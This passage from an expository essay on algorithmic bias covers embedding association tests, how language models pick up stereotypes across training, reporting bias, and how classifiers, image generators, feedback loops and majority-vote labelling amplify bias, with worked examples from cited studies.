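|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects; pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American or African American names; pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names; career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
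| Maths or arts; male or female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science or arts; male or female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young or old people's names; pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The "subjects" are people in one column and words in the other, so the columns are not on the same scale. The figure of 1.81 therefore does not mean that the embeddings were more sexist than the volunteers.

The researchers also tested names from a famous hiring experiment. The experimenters had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicants' names, and those with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embeddings, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, the same as for flowers and insects. The formula does not distinguish between the association with names, which may keep people from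 getting jobs, and the harmless one with flowers and insects.

The three researchers had made this point more forcefully in a draft the year before, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). The published title dropped "necessarily". In the draft, they argued that even an unbiased algorithm should be expected to find bias, because "bias is the regularities discovered". They defined prejudice as bias that has harmful consequences, and argued that no purely algorithmic method can remove it because recognising it requires knowledge of a society. This is close to what Nishant and colleagues say about formal rationality, except that the draft traces the bias to human culture rather than to the algorithm.

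Some of the associations reflected facts rather than prejudices. Across 50 American occupations, the strength of the link between an occupation's vector and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in the occupation. For names that both sexes use, the corresponding correlation with census figures was 0.84. The text evidently contains a good deal of accurate information about which jobs men and women do. But a correlation only shows that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a model that overestimated the share of women by 10 percentage points in every occupation would still have a correlation of 1 with the true figures.

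Another weakness of the test is that it measures only relative association. *ML-EAT* (2024) breaks the result for young and old people's names into its components and finds that both groups' names were associated with pleasantness, but the young names more strongly. The effect size of 1.21 alone might suggest that the text links old people with unpleasantness. Someone who wanted to correct the bias would need to know whether old people's names were linked with unpleasantness or just less strongly with pleasantness.

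### When the associations appear

Embeddings show only the result of training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed the process itself by examining over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of language models saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish their checkpoints.

The main measure of bias uses CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of 1,677 pairs of sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 0.5 means no overall leaning. The researchers also used 2,106 items from a second benchmark, StereoSet, which works in much the same way.

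The version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters scored 0.461 on CrowS-Pairs, a measure of stereotyping, before any training. Its score was 0.549 after 10,000 of the 1.9 million pretraining steps, 0.581 after 130,000 and 0.597 at the end. Yahia and colleagues found that the score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. Those steps accounted for 88% of the total increase, and the first 10,000 alone accounted for nearly two-thirds. The model kept getting better at answering science questions and interpreting ambiguous pronouns long after its stereotyping score had levelled off.

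The researchers suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which the model learns along with the rest of the language. As evidence, they report that the bias score and the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints. This is weak on its own, since any two measures that rise early in training will correlate.

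A better test compared individual pairs of sentences with the training text. One pair was "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In a sample of the training text, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information of "Italy" with each adjective, counting words up to 40 places apart, and subtracted one from the other. They then tested whether this difference correlated with how strongly the model favoured the stereotyped sentence, adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. An untrained model showed no correlation. From step 2,000 onwards the correlation was consistently positive on both benchmarks and in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and it also held for most types of bias when they were analysed separately. Because this analysis compares different pairs at the same point in training, the general rise in scores cannot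 explain the correlation.

This is still only a correlation, and showing that the text causes the bias requires changing the text. The study has some evidence of this kind, from 25 models that other researchers had trained in the same way on 25 different mixtures of data. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. The lowest score came from a model trained on only the top 3% of a web collection, as ranked by a filter for educational text, while the unfiltered collection produced 59.2%. That gap is too large to be noise in the benchmark, so the training text affects the score. On StereoSet, however, the same filter lowered the score by only two points, which is within the margin of error.

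Other changes had no consistent effect. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping the top 10% of documents according to another quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Yahia and colleagues point out that changing the proportions of two collections in a mix did not steadily raise or lower the StereoSet score. But the five scores lie between 61.0% and 63.5%, each uncertain by about two points either way, so the differences may be due to chance.

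A model's social judgements depend on its random seed as well as its training text. The seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. Ten smaller Pythia models learned from the same data and differed only in their seed. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores were similar, from 48.8% to 52.8%, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 pairs, so a net change in 14 of them accounts for the whole range. Even so, two companies that tested different models from this group could reach different conclusions about their treatment of overweight people, and neither the data nor the design would explain why. Separating the two influences more cleanly requires experiments that give different pretrained models the same later training.

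### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training did not lower the OLMo 2 model's overall score on CrowS-Pairs, which was 0.597 both at the end of pretraining and after post-training. During post-training, the score for race fell from 0.600 to 0.563, while the score for nationality rose from 0.532 to 0.579.

Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal states of three models from different families. They disrupted each model's representation of the word for the social group, such as "Italy", then restored its internal state at one point at a time to see where the leaning towards the stereotype returned. The same points mattered before and after post-training. States copied from the pretrained version restored the leaning in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own states did, and the reverse was also true. After post-training, the strength of the leaning changed modestly,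 and the direction differed between models. For stereotypes about professions, it grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The researchers conclude that effective measures against bias have to begin in pretraining.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The benchmarks measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence that someone else has written, whereas post-training mainly shapes what the model writes when someone asks it a question. A model could therefore assign a high probability to a stereotype without endorsing it in an answer. Determining whether chatbots treat people unfairly requires audits of their decisions.

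The researchers tried BBQ, a benchmark that requires answers. One of its questions is whether a janitor or a scientist failed classes in high school, when the text gives no way to know. The smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question was, and they still did so after post-training. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, such a model gets a bias score near zero without being fair.

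In CrowS-Pairs, an untrained model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 21% of the religious pairs. The model had learned nothing about religion, so something about the wording of those sentences must affect the score. Pretraining more than doubled the figure to 43%, although a score below 50% would by itself suggest a bias against the stereotype. The change in a score is therefore more informative than its level. The study includes no model with more than 13 billion parameters, so it does not show how far the same pattern holds in the much larger models that most people use.

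### Why text is not a plain record of the world

A model that predicts text perfectly has learned what people write, but people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this discrepancy reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Per mile travelled in the United States, a motorcycle was roughly 650 times as likely to crash as an aeroplane, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

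Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons why people don't write about things in proportion to how often they occur. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more, so people mention that a pencil is blue but seldom that it is yellow. The second is that some subjects interest people more than others, regardless of how rare they are.

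The same habits probably affect how writers describe social groups. A writer is more likely to specify "male nurse" than "female nurse", because readers would otherwise assume a woman. The word "male" could then be strongly associated with "nurse" even in a text that mostly refers to nurses as "she". Reporting bias can therefore hide a stereotype as well as exaggerate one, depending on which words a researcher counts.

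Researchers have studied the effect on models mostly with less sensitive topics, such as colour. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that language models inherit reporting bias about colours from their training text. Earlier work had taken the true colours of objects from Wikipedia, which has the same bias, so this study used people's judgements instead. Text was a poorer guide for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several, as one would expect if people rarely mention that bananas are yellow.

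Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that GPT-3 and PaLM, two of the largest language models of the time, were significantly better than smaller ones at naming an object's typical colour and came closer to human judgements. This is a real objection to the idea that a model can only reproduce how often words appear together. If enough passages imply that bananas are yellow, a model that predicts text well can infer this, even if "green banana" is the more common phrase.

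But a model cannot learn what its training text barely contains. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the image captions used to train models. Someone who posts a photograph writes "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". In a collection of about two billion captions, only an estimated 0.1% described the relative positions of things in a way that a model could learn from the image. Models did badly at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, and open models scored an average of 54 points below people. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not produce these skills. Annotators given more detailed instructions did supply more of the missing information, writing two to three times as many descriptions of number and position for the same images.

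These findings complicate the claim by Nishant and colleagues that algorithms produce bias even from data generated in a largely bias-free context. The caption writers were not prejudiced against counting and were communicating normally with other people, yet their captions were a statistically biased sample of what the photographs showed. When an unprejudiced source leads to biased output, the bias may therefore come from the data rather than the calculation. The problem also affects people. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals fit the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

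### Age and gender online

It is usually hard to say how far text about social groups departs from the truth, because there is no agreed measure of, say, how lazy Italians are. Age is an exception. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of women and men online with American census data, which show no systematic age difference between the sexes in the workforce. In almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from sites such as YouTube, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, women were consistently younger than men. In both production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older.

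Some of this bias can arise even when every picture is accurate. For celebrities, the researchers knew each person's true age at the time of the photograph, and the women on IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The distortion came from which people appeared and how often.

The same pattern appeared in nine language models trained on internet text. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated each of 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chairman of the board", with men and with old age. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87. They also predicted real age differences between occupations, so the models had learned some accurate information along with the distortion.

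Researchers had a version of ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. For the same occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average than the men and gave them almost a year less experience. When it then scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher. Age helped men more than women, but young women scored higher than young men.

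The images people see can shift their judgements too. In an experiment, 459 Americans searched for pictures either of someone in an occupation or of things like apples and guitars. Compared with people who had searched for things, those who estimated an occupation's average age just after finding a picture of a woman in it put the age 1.75 years lower, and those who had found a man put it 0.64 years higher. If people carry such estimates into their writing, the distortion will become slightly more common in the text that later models learn from.

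## How training can enlarge a bias already in the data

Suppose that 66 of every 100 photographs taken in kitchens show a woman and 34 show a man. A model has to say which it is, but the person has turned away and the picture gives no other clue. If the model answers "woman" in a share *r* of such cases, its expected accuracy is

0.66*r* + 0.34(1 − *r*) = 0.34 + 0.32*r*.

Answering "woman" in proportion to the data, with *r* = 0.66, is right about 55% of the time. Accuracy rises with *r*, so the most accurate policy is to answer "woman" every time, which is right 66% of the time. Maximising accuracy therefore turns a 66% majority in the data into 100% of the answers.

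This is consistent with the earlier result that a model which predicts text perfectly matches the frequencies in it. That result was about the logarithmic penalty, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the final answer is right. Engineers usually train classifiers with the logarithmic penalty, so the probabilities may be quite accurate. In that case, the exaggeration happens when a program turns every probability above 0.5 into the answer "woman".

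Most pictures contain clues, so the effect is usually partial. Suppose a share *u* of the pictures of each sex is unclear. If the model is right about every clear picture and answers "woman" for every unclear one, it will answer "woman" for 0.66 + 0.34*u* of all pictures, or 83% if half are unclear. Its only mistakes will be calling some men women.

In the earlier equation, where the gap in the outputs is *a* + *k* × the gap in the data, this is amplification with *a* = 0, but *k* varies with the gap in the data. When the picture gives no clue, a gap of 32 percentage points between women and men becomes 100, so *k* is about 3. If the data contained 51 women and 49 men, a gap of 2 points would also become 100, and *k* would be 50. In ambiguous cases, even data that are "largely" free of bias can lead to total bias in the outputs, although the model has learned the proportions in the data correctly.

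### Measuring amplification in pictures

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this effect in two image-recognition systems. One learned from about 60,000 pictures of 212 activities to identify the activity and who was performing it. The other learned from 25,000 pictures to identify 66 kinds of object and the gender of the person shown. Both systems predicted gender jointly with the activity or objects, so a prediction that someone was cooking could influence the prediction of that person's gender.

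For each activity, the researchers calculated women's share of the pictures that showed a woman or a man. They then compared the share in the training data with the share in the model's answers for new pictures. For cooking, women's share rose from 66% to 84%. By the calculation above, we would expect this rise if about 53% of the cooking pictures gave the model no usable clue to the person's gender.

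On average, the majority gender's share grew by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. For activities that were already more than 70% male or female, it grew by 7.2 points. The effect varied widely between activities. Men's share of the people serving fell from 40% to 12%, but fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the amplification by requiring the share of men in the model's answers, over the whole set of new pictures, to stay within 5 points of the share in the training data. The program then changed the answers where doing so lowered the model's score least. Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy, so much of it evidently came from pictures where the original answer had scored only slightly higher than the alternative.

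Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure, including that it can give the wrong direction for a bias when one group is more common overall. The object dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure counted ovens as biased towards men, although men were less common near ovens than elsewhere. When the model then associated ovens even more strongly with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

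The older measure also mixes two kinds of mistake. A model may think it sees a keyboard because the person is a man, or think the person is a man because it sees a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two by writing *A* for an attribute such as gender and *T* for a task such as spotting a keyboard. For every group *a* and label *t*, their measure of the influence of attribute on task starts with the change

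Δ(a, t) = P(model predicts t | a) − P(t | a),

where P(t | a) is the share of group *a* that really has the label. They then set y(a, t) to 1 if the group and label occur together more often than chance would produce, meaning that P(a, t) > P(a) × P(t), and to 0 otherwise. The measure is the average over all pairs of groups and labels:

BiasAmp = average of [y × Δ − (1 − y) × Δ].

The *y* makes an increase count as amplification if the group already had the label unusually often, and a decrease count if the group had it unusually rarely. Suppose 30 of the 40 women in a dataset are painting, and 10 of the 40 men are. A model predicts that 90% of the women and 10% of the men are painting. Δ is 0.15 for women, with *y* = 1, and −0.15 for men, with *y* = 0. Each group contributes 0.15, so the amplification, which is the average, is 0.15. Swapping *a* and *t* in the formula for Δ measures influence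 in the other direction.

Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the error was in how the model recognised gender, because it predicted men too often in pictures of keyboards but predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. A company that didn't need to know anyone's gender could remove this bias by not having the model predict gender.

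The object model called 75.6% of people men, when 71.2% actually were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for answering "man" until the overall proportion of men was right. By the older measure, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas Zhao and colleagues' remedy had only reduced it to 0.021. This fits the derivation well, because most of the average amplification came from the rule that converted the model's scores into answers and could be removed without retraining the model or changing its data.

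### Experiments with artificial groups

Photographs of women and men differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes amplification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) instead used groups with no social meaning. The researchers took standard collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and other things, and randomly labelled half of the categories "positive" and half "negative". They then inverted the colours of some pictures to make one group and used the unchanged pictures as the other.

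To control the bias, they inverted the colours of a fraction 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. When ε is 0, half of each group is inverted, so the colours don't help predict the right answer. When ε is 0.3, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted, so a model can do fairly well by checking the colours and ignoring what the picture shows. When ε is 0.5, all the negative pictures and none of the positive ones are inverted, so a model can classify every picture by its colours.

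Hall and colleagues used Wang and Russakovsky's measure and found no amplification at ε = 0, but consistent amplification at intermediate values. The amplification was generally stronger when the data were more biased, until the bias came close to its maximum and had little room to grow. Models can therefore amplify a bias that has nothing to do with prejudice, values or context, as long as some feature is a useful but imperfect guide to the answer.

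Amplification also depended on the model's capacity, meaning roughly how complicated a pattern it can learn. Very limited models amplified the bias a lot, models of medium capacity less, and the largest ones more again. Hall and colleagues suggest that a limited model has to rely on features that are easy to detect, such as inverted colours, while a large model can recognise both the colours and the object and uses the colours to become more confident in its answer.

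Engineers often limit a model's effective capacity with weight decay, which keeps its parameters small. Accuracy was highest with weight decay set to 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so tuning for accuracy did not minimise amplification. Beyond a certain point, more training data also reduced amplification. Models trained on very small datasets amplified the bias little too, probably because they had not learned it.

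Amplification also changed during training. Early on, models became accurate on pictures whose colours matched the usual answer but did very badly on the exceptions. As they learned to recognise the objects, their accuracy on the exceptions improved and amplification fell. To check that amplification occurred because inversion was easy to recognise, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the model had to say whether a picture was inverted and the object in it determined the group. Early in training, the model then reduced the bias instead of amplifying it.

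In a further test, the researchers blended two photographs, one of the object to classify and one of an object that marked the group. When the group's photograph was faint, models reduced the bias. As it became more prominent relative to the other, the measured amplification rose and eventually became positive, meaning that models enlarged the bias. If the same is true of text, comment moderation should be prone to amplification, because a filter can easily detect that a comment mentions immigrants but has much more difficulty detecting whether it is abusive.

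### Amplification as a gap in errors

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, define amplification differently, as an increase in the performance gap between two groups when one model serves both instead of each having its own. In their illustration, a straight line separates the two kinds of item in a simple group, but only a curve separates them in a more complex one. Even with separate models, performance is better on the simple group. Training one model on both groups can widen the gap.

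Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. Let R₁ and R₂ be the expected errors for groups 1 and 2 on new data. The theory compares

- the expected disparity, |R₂(model trained on group 2) − R₁(model trained on group 1)|, and
- the observed disparity, |R₂(joint model) − R₁(joint model)|.

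Amplification is the disparity observed with a shared model divided by the disparity expected from separate models. Sharing a model has widened the gap if this ratio is above 1 and narrowed it if the ratio is below 1. If separate filters would misjudge 4% of one group's comments and 6% of the other's, and a shared filter misjudges 3% and 9%, the gap grows from 2 to 6 percentage points and the ratio is 3.

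A joint model can widen the gap even if both groups are the same size. Suppose the right answer is *x* for group 1 and 2*x* for group 2, and that *x* averages zero in both groups but has a variance of 4 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. With plenty of data, separate models would learn slopes very close to 1 and 2, and both errors would be close to zero. A joint model without group information has to use one slope *w* for everyone. The average squared error is smallest when 4(*w* − 1)² + (*w* − 2)² is smallest, which gives *w* = 1.2. The errors are then 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 for group 1 and 0.8² = 0.64 for group 2. The slope is closer to the right one for group 1 because that group's larger values of *x* turn the same mistake in the slope into a larger error.

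Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for this in models trained on limited data with many features and noisy labels, and checked them with simulations. They confirmed that the ratio can exceed 1 even when groups are the same size and there are no spurious correlations (misleading associations that hold only in part of the data). When there were more features than examples, models with more parameters than examples amplified the gap. The theory covers only linear models, though these share some behaviour with simple neural networks.

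Sharing a model can also help. In one experiment, researchers randomly coloured images of handwritten digits red or green, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The wrong labels made a model trained only on green digits perform worse. A joint model, which also learned from the red digits, performed about equally well on both colours, so the ratio was below 1.

The two definitions of amplification can give different results. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its predictions hardly amplified the racial differences in the data, yet it wrongly labelled people from one racial group as high-risk much more often than people from the other.

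They also give different results for the misreading claim. Suppose the newspaper's moderators removed 5% of immigrants' comments and 5% of everyone else's, all of them abusive. The model removes these too, but it also removes harmless comments that report insults, bringing the totals to 7% of immigrants' comments and 5.2% of everyone else's. The data contain no bias for the directional measure to compare this with, so *y* is 0 for every pair. If the measure counts both "remove" and "keep", as Hall and colleagues did with their two classes, each increase in removals cancels the matching decrease in comments kept, and the amplification is zero even though the model has created a gap of 1.8 percentage points.

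Such a measure therefore cannot detect a bias that the model creates when the data has none. For the same reason, finding no amplification at ε = 0 is weak evidence against the misreading claim. The experiment also gave the models no reason to treat the groups differently at ε = 0, since inverted and ordinary pictures showed the same objects. Immigrants' comments, by contrast, differ from other people's in what they report.

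Measured by errors, the filter clearly disadvantages immigrants, since it misjudges 2% of their comments and 0.2% of other readers'. The theory by Subramonian and colleagues offers the misreading claim some support, because it shows that fitting one model can add to a disparity even when the data have none of the usual defects. But neither definition of amplification isolates misreading. The joint model in the example with two slopes fails because it cannot follow two rules at once, not because it misreads anyone's values, and telling it which group each case belongs to would solve the problem by more calculation. And if separate filters for immigrants and other readers made the same mistakes about reported insults, the ratio would be 1, and the whole disparity would count as a difference in how difficult the two groups' comments are.

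### How noisy human judgements make amplification worse

The derivation implies that amplification should be worst when the training examples contain few reliable clues. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this as part of experiments with 1,401 people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

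The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified new sets of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why, they trained it again on other labels. The table shows how far the rate of "more sad" exceeded 50% in each case.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0% | 1% |
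| Correct answers with a few changed | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| People's answers | 63% | 3% | 15% |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3% | 50% |

The same 3% bias stayed at 3%, grew fivefold or became total, depending on how noisy the labels were. When the labels were random, the faces contained no clue to the right answer, so the network maximised its accuracy by outputting "more sad" every time. This is the same effect as in the kitchen example, with 53% in place of 66%. When the labels were almost all correct, the network could nearly always get the answer from the faces, so the slight excess of "more sad" labels had little influence.

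People disagree with one another, and with their own earlier judgements, about whether a face is sad or a comment is abusive. Because these judgements are inconsistent, a model trained on them may enlarge a slight shared bias far more than one trained on, say, chess results. More careful moderators could therefore reduce the amplification even if they kept the same slight bias.

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether people would pick up the network's bias. A new group of 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer to each, and could then change their own. At the start, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad".

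Other people's answers did not have this effect. When a group of participants learned from the original 50 people's answers, they said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original 53%. People who then saw that group's answers did not become more biased. Part of the difference came from how participants regarded their partner. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants ended up saying "more sad" 55% of the time instead of 61%. Human answers presented as coming from an AI had a similar effect.

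In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to the usual variation.

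Glickman and Sharot's third experiment tested a social judgement. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. They then had 100 people choose, from six faces, the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. The rate did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

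These experiments support two parts of a feedback loop: a network amplifies people's slight bias, and the network's bias then affects people. The researchers did not train a second network on the influenced answers, so they did not observe the bias growing round after round. It is also unclear how long the effect on people lasts.

### When captions and prompts do not match

Some of the amplification that researchers have measured may come from differences between the training captions and the test prompts. Stable Diffusion learned from pictures with captions that people had written for many purposes, but researchers usually test it with bare prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined how much this difference affects measured amplification.

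They generated 500 pictures for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts. For each occupation, they calculated how far the share of women in the generated pictures was from 50%, then subtracted the corresponding distance for training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. By this measure, the generator seemed to amplify the bias by 12.6 percentage points on average.

The captions explain much of the difference. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Captions stated the gender in 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The model is therefore more likely to associate a picture of a female mechanic with "female mechanic" than with "mechanic" alone. In the researchers' example of engineers, women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures but only 10% of those whose captions did not mention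 gender. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated, which matched their share of the training pictures with captions like the prompt.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with more suitable captions. Leaving out those that specified gender reduced the average amplification to 8.7 points. Choosing the captions most similar in wording to the prompts reduced it to 6.8, and doing both reduced it to 4.4. When they used the training captions as prompts, amplification was only 0.7 points, partly because some of those captions specified which gender to draw. Among captions that did not, it was 2.1.

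This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between a dataset and a model's outputs, including some used to argue that algorithms create bias. But for the prompt "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation, 8.7 points of the mismatch remained even after both corrections. The pictures are also just as skewed as before. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman 10% of the time from a model whose training pictures of engineers were 25% female. The mismatch shows that the model has learned its captions faithfully, and that a newspaper editor or advertiser who types a request without further detail is likely to see the stereotype at its strongest.

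### Tests on language models

The right comparison is even harder to find for language models, because most sentences can continue in more than one acceptable way. Wang and Russakovsky had one model, FitBERT, fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, and compared the same answers with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she". It was 0.037, only just distinguishable from zero, relative to how often the words occurred together in Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text. Relative to American labour statistics, it was −0.125. The rising stereotype scores that Yahia and colleagues recorded during pretraining do not show amplification, because they compare the model with an even split and not with its training text.

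*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) nevertheless argues that language models amplify human biases rather than just reproduce them, and that cleaner data will not be enough. It says that studies typically find larger effects in the models than in their training data or in the people who produced it. The comparisons with people have a weakness much like the one Seshadri and colleagues found, because answering a psychologist's question is a different task from writing the text. The paper's other example, which may be more important, is that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. Their training data is unlikely to contain this preference. If it doesn't, the bias is new, and no value of *k* could account for it.

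Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) provide more direct evidence on post-training in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They used OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked the version with 7 billion parameters to write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, without telling it the people's gender, then used another model to identify the gender it had chosen.

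The model became more likely to write about a woman at every stage of post-training. The odds were 2.31 times as high as in the pretrained model after training on sample instructions, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after training on tasks that a program can check. If half of the pretrained model's characters had been women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that share to 76%. Women were more common in the stories than in the American workforce, except in the most male-dominated occupations.

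Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the roughly 2.1 million sample instructions and replies. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The researchers conclude that the surplus is too small to explain the change. The model shifted towards women in general while its occupational stereotypes persisted, which looks more like a change in *a* than in *k* in the earlier equation. This differs from the usual kind of amplification, in which a model simply exaggerates existing differences between occupations.

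The pretrained model, however, cannot follow instructions, so it received the opening of a first-person story, while the later versions received a request for a story. This difference in prompts may explain some of the first increase, as with the image captions. The later versions all received the same request, and the odds still rose by about 36% among them. The audit covered only the sample instructions, so the preference data could have caused that rise.

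A language model can also amplify a bias when it generates text for further training. Programs often adjust the probabilities of possible next words with a setting called temperature, *T*. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to 1. If "she" has a probability of 0.8 and "he" has 0.2, a temperature of 0.9 raises "she" to 0.824. If each new model learned the proportions in the previous model's text perfectly and generated text at the same temperature, "she" would reach 0.98 after ten rounds, while an even split would stay even.

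*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the same temperature, 0.9, in experiments on this kind of loop. A model with half a billion parameters writes short biographies and then trains on them. The paper uses 0.9 because it gave the best balance between variety and resemblance to human writing, not because of its effect on bias. Some of the biographies continue the opening words of real ones, which should slow the drift by reintroducing the original proportions in each round.

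## How ratings by many people become a single target

Glickman and Sharot trained their network on each person's answers without merging them. Developers often ask several people about the same item instead, and merge their answers before training. The newspaper might write instructions ("Is this comment offensive?"), recruit raters online and show each comment to five of them. If at least three say yes, the newspaper labels the comment "offensive" in the training data and leaves out any dissenting answers.

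### What a majority vote does to disagreement

Suppose that 30% of people find a certain phrase offensive. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen raters will object to it is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16,

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four people out of five. The phrase therefore gets the label "offensive" about 16% of the time. Three raters would give it that label 22% of the time, 25 raters 2% of the time, and 101 raters less than once in 10,000 times.

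With more raters, the label becomes more reliable: a second panel would almost certainly agree with the first. But it is reliable only as a measure of what the majority thinks. As the panel grows, it becomes harder to see from the data that nearly a third of readers object. If the phrase describes those readers, a majority vote means that other people decide whether it insults them.

Training does not require merging the labels. If the newspaper kept every rater's answer as a separate example, the logarithmic penalty would be lowest when the model gave "offensive" a probability of 0.3, for the same reason that a language model learns to continue with "she" as often as its training text does. Merging the labels removes the disagreement, but a developer who still has the individual answers can restore it. The newspaper would still have to decide whether to hide a comment that offends 30% of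 its readers, but it would make that decision knowingly.

Voting also magnifies any mistake that most raters share, so adding raters reduces errors only where most people are right. If 60% of people wrongly take a harmless phrase for an insult, a panel of five will label it offensive 68% of the time. That rises to 85% for a panel of 25 and 98% for a panel of 101.

### What raters bring with them

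The data used to train comment filters provides good evidence of such shared mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used datasets. They found that tweets with the typical features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, tended to get higher toxicity ratings. They report that models trained on these datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or written by people who identified themselves as African American.

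Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and compared their predictions for African American and Standard American English. They found systematic racial bias in all five.

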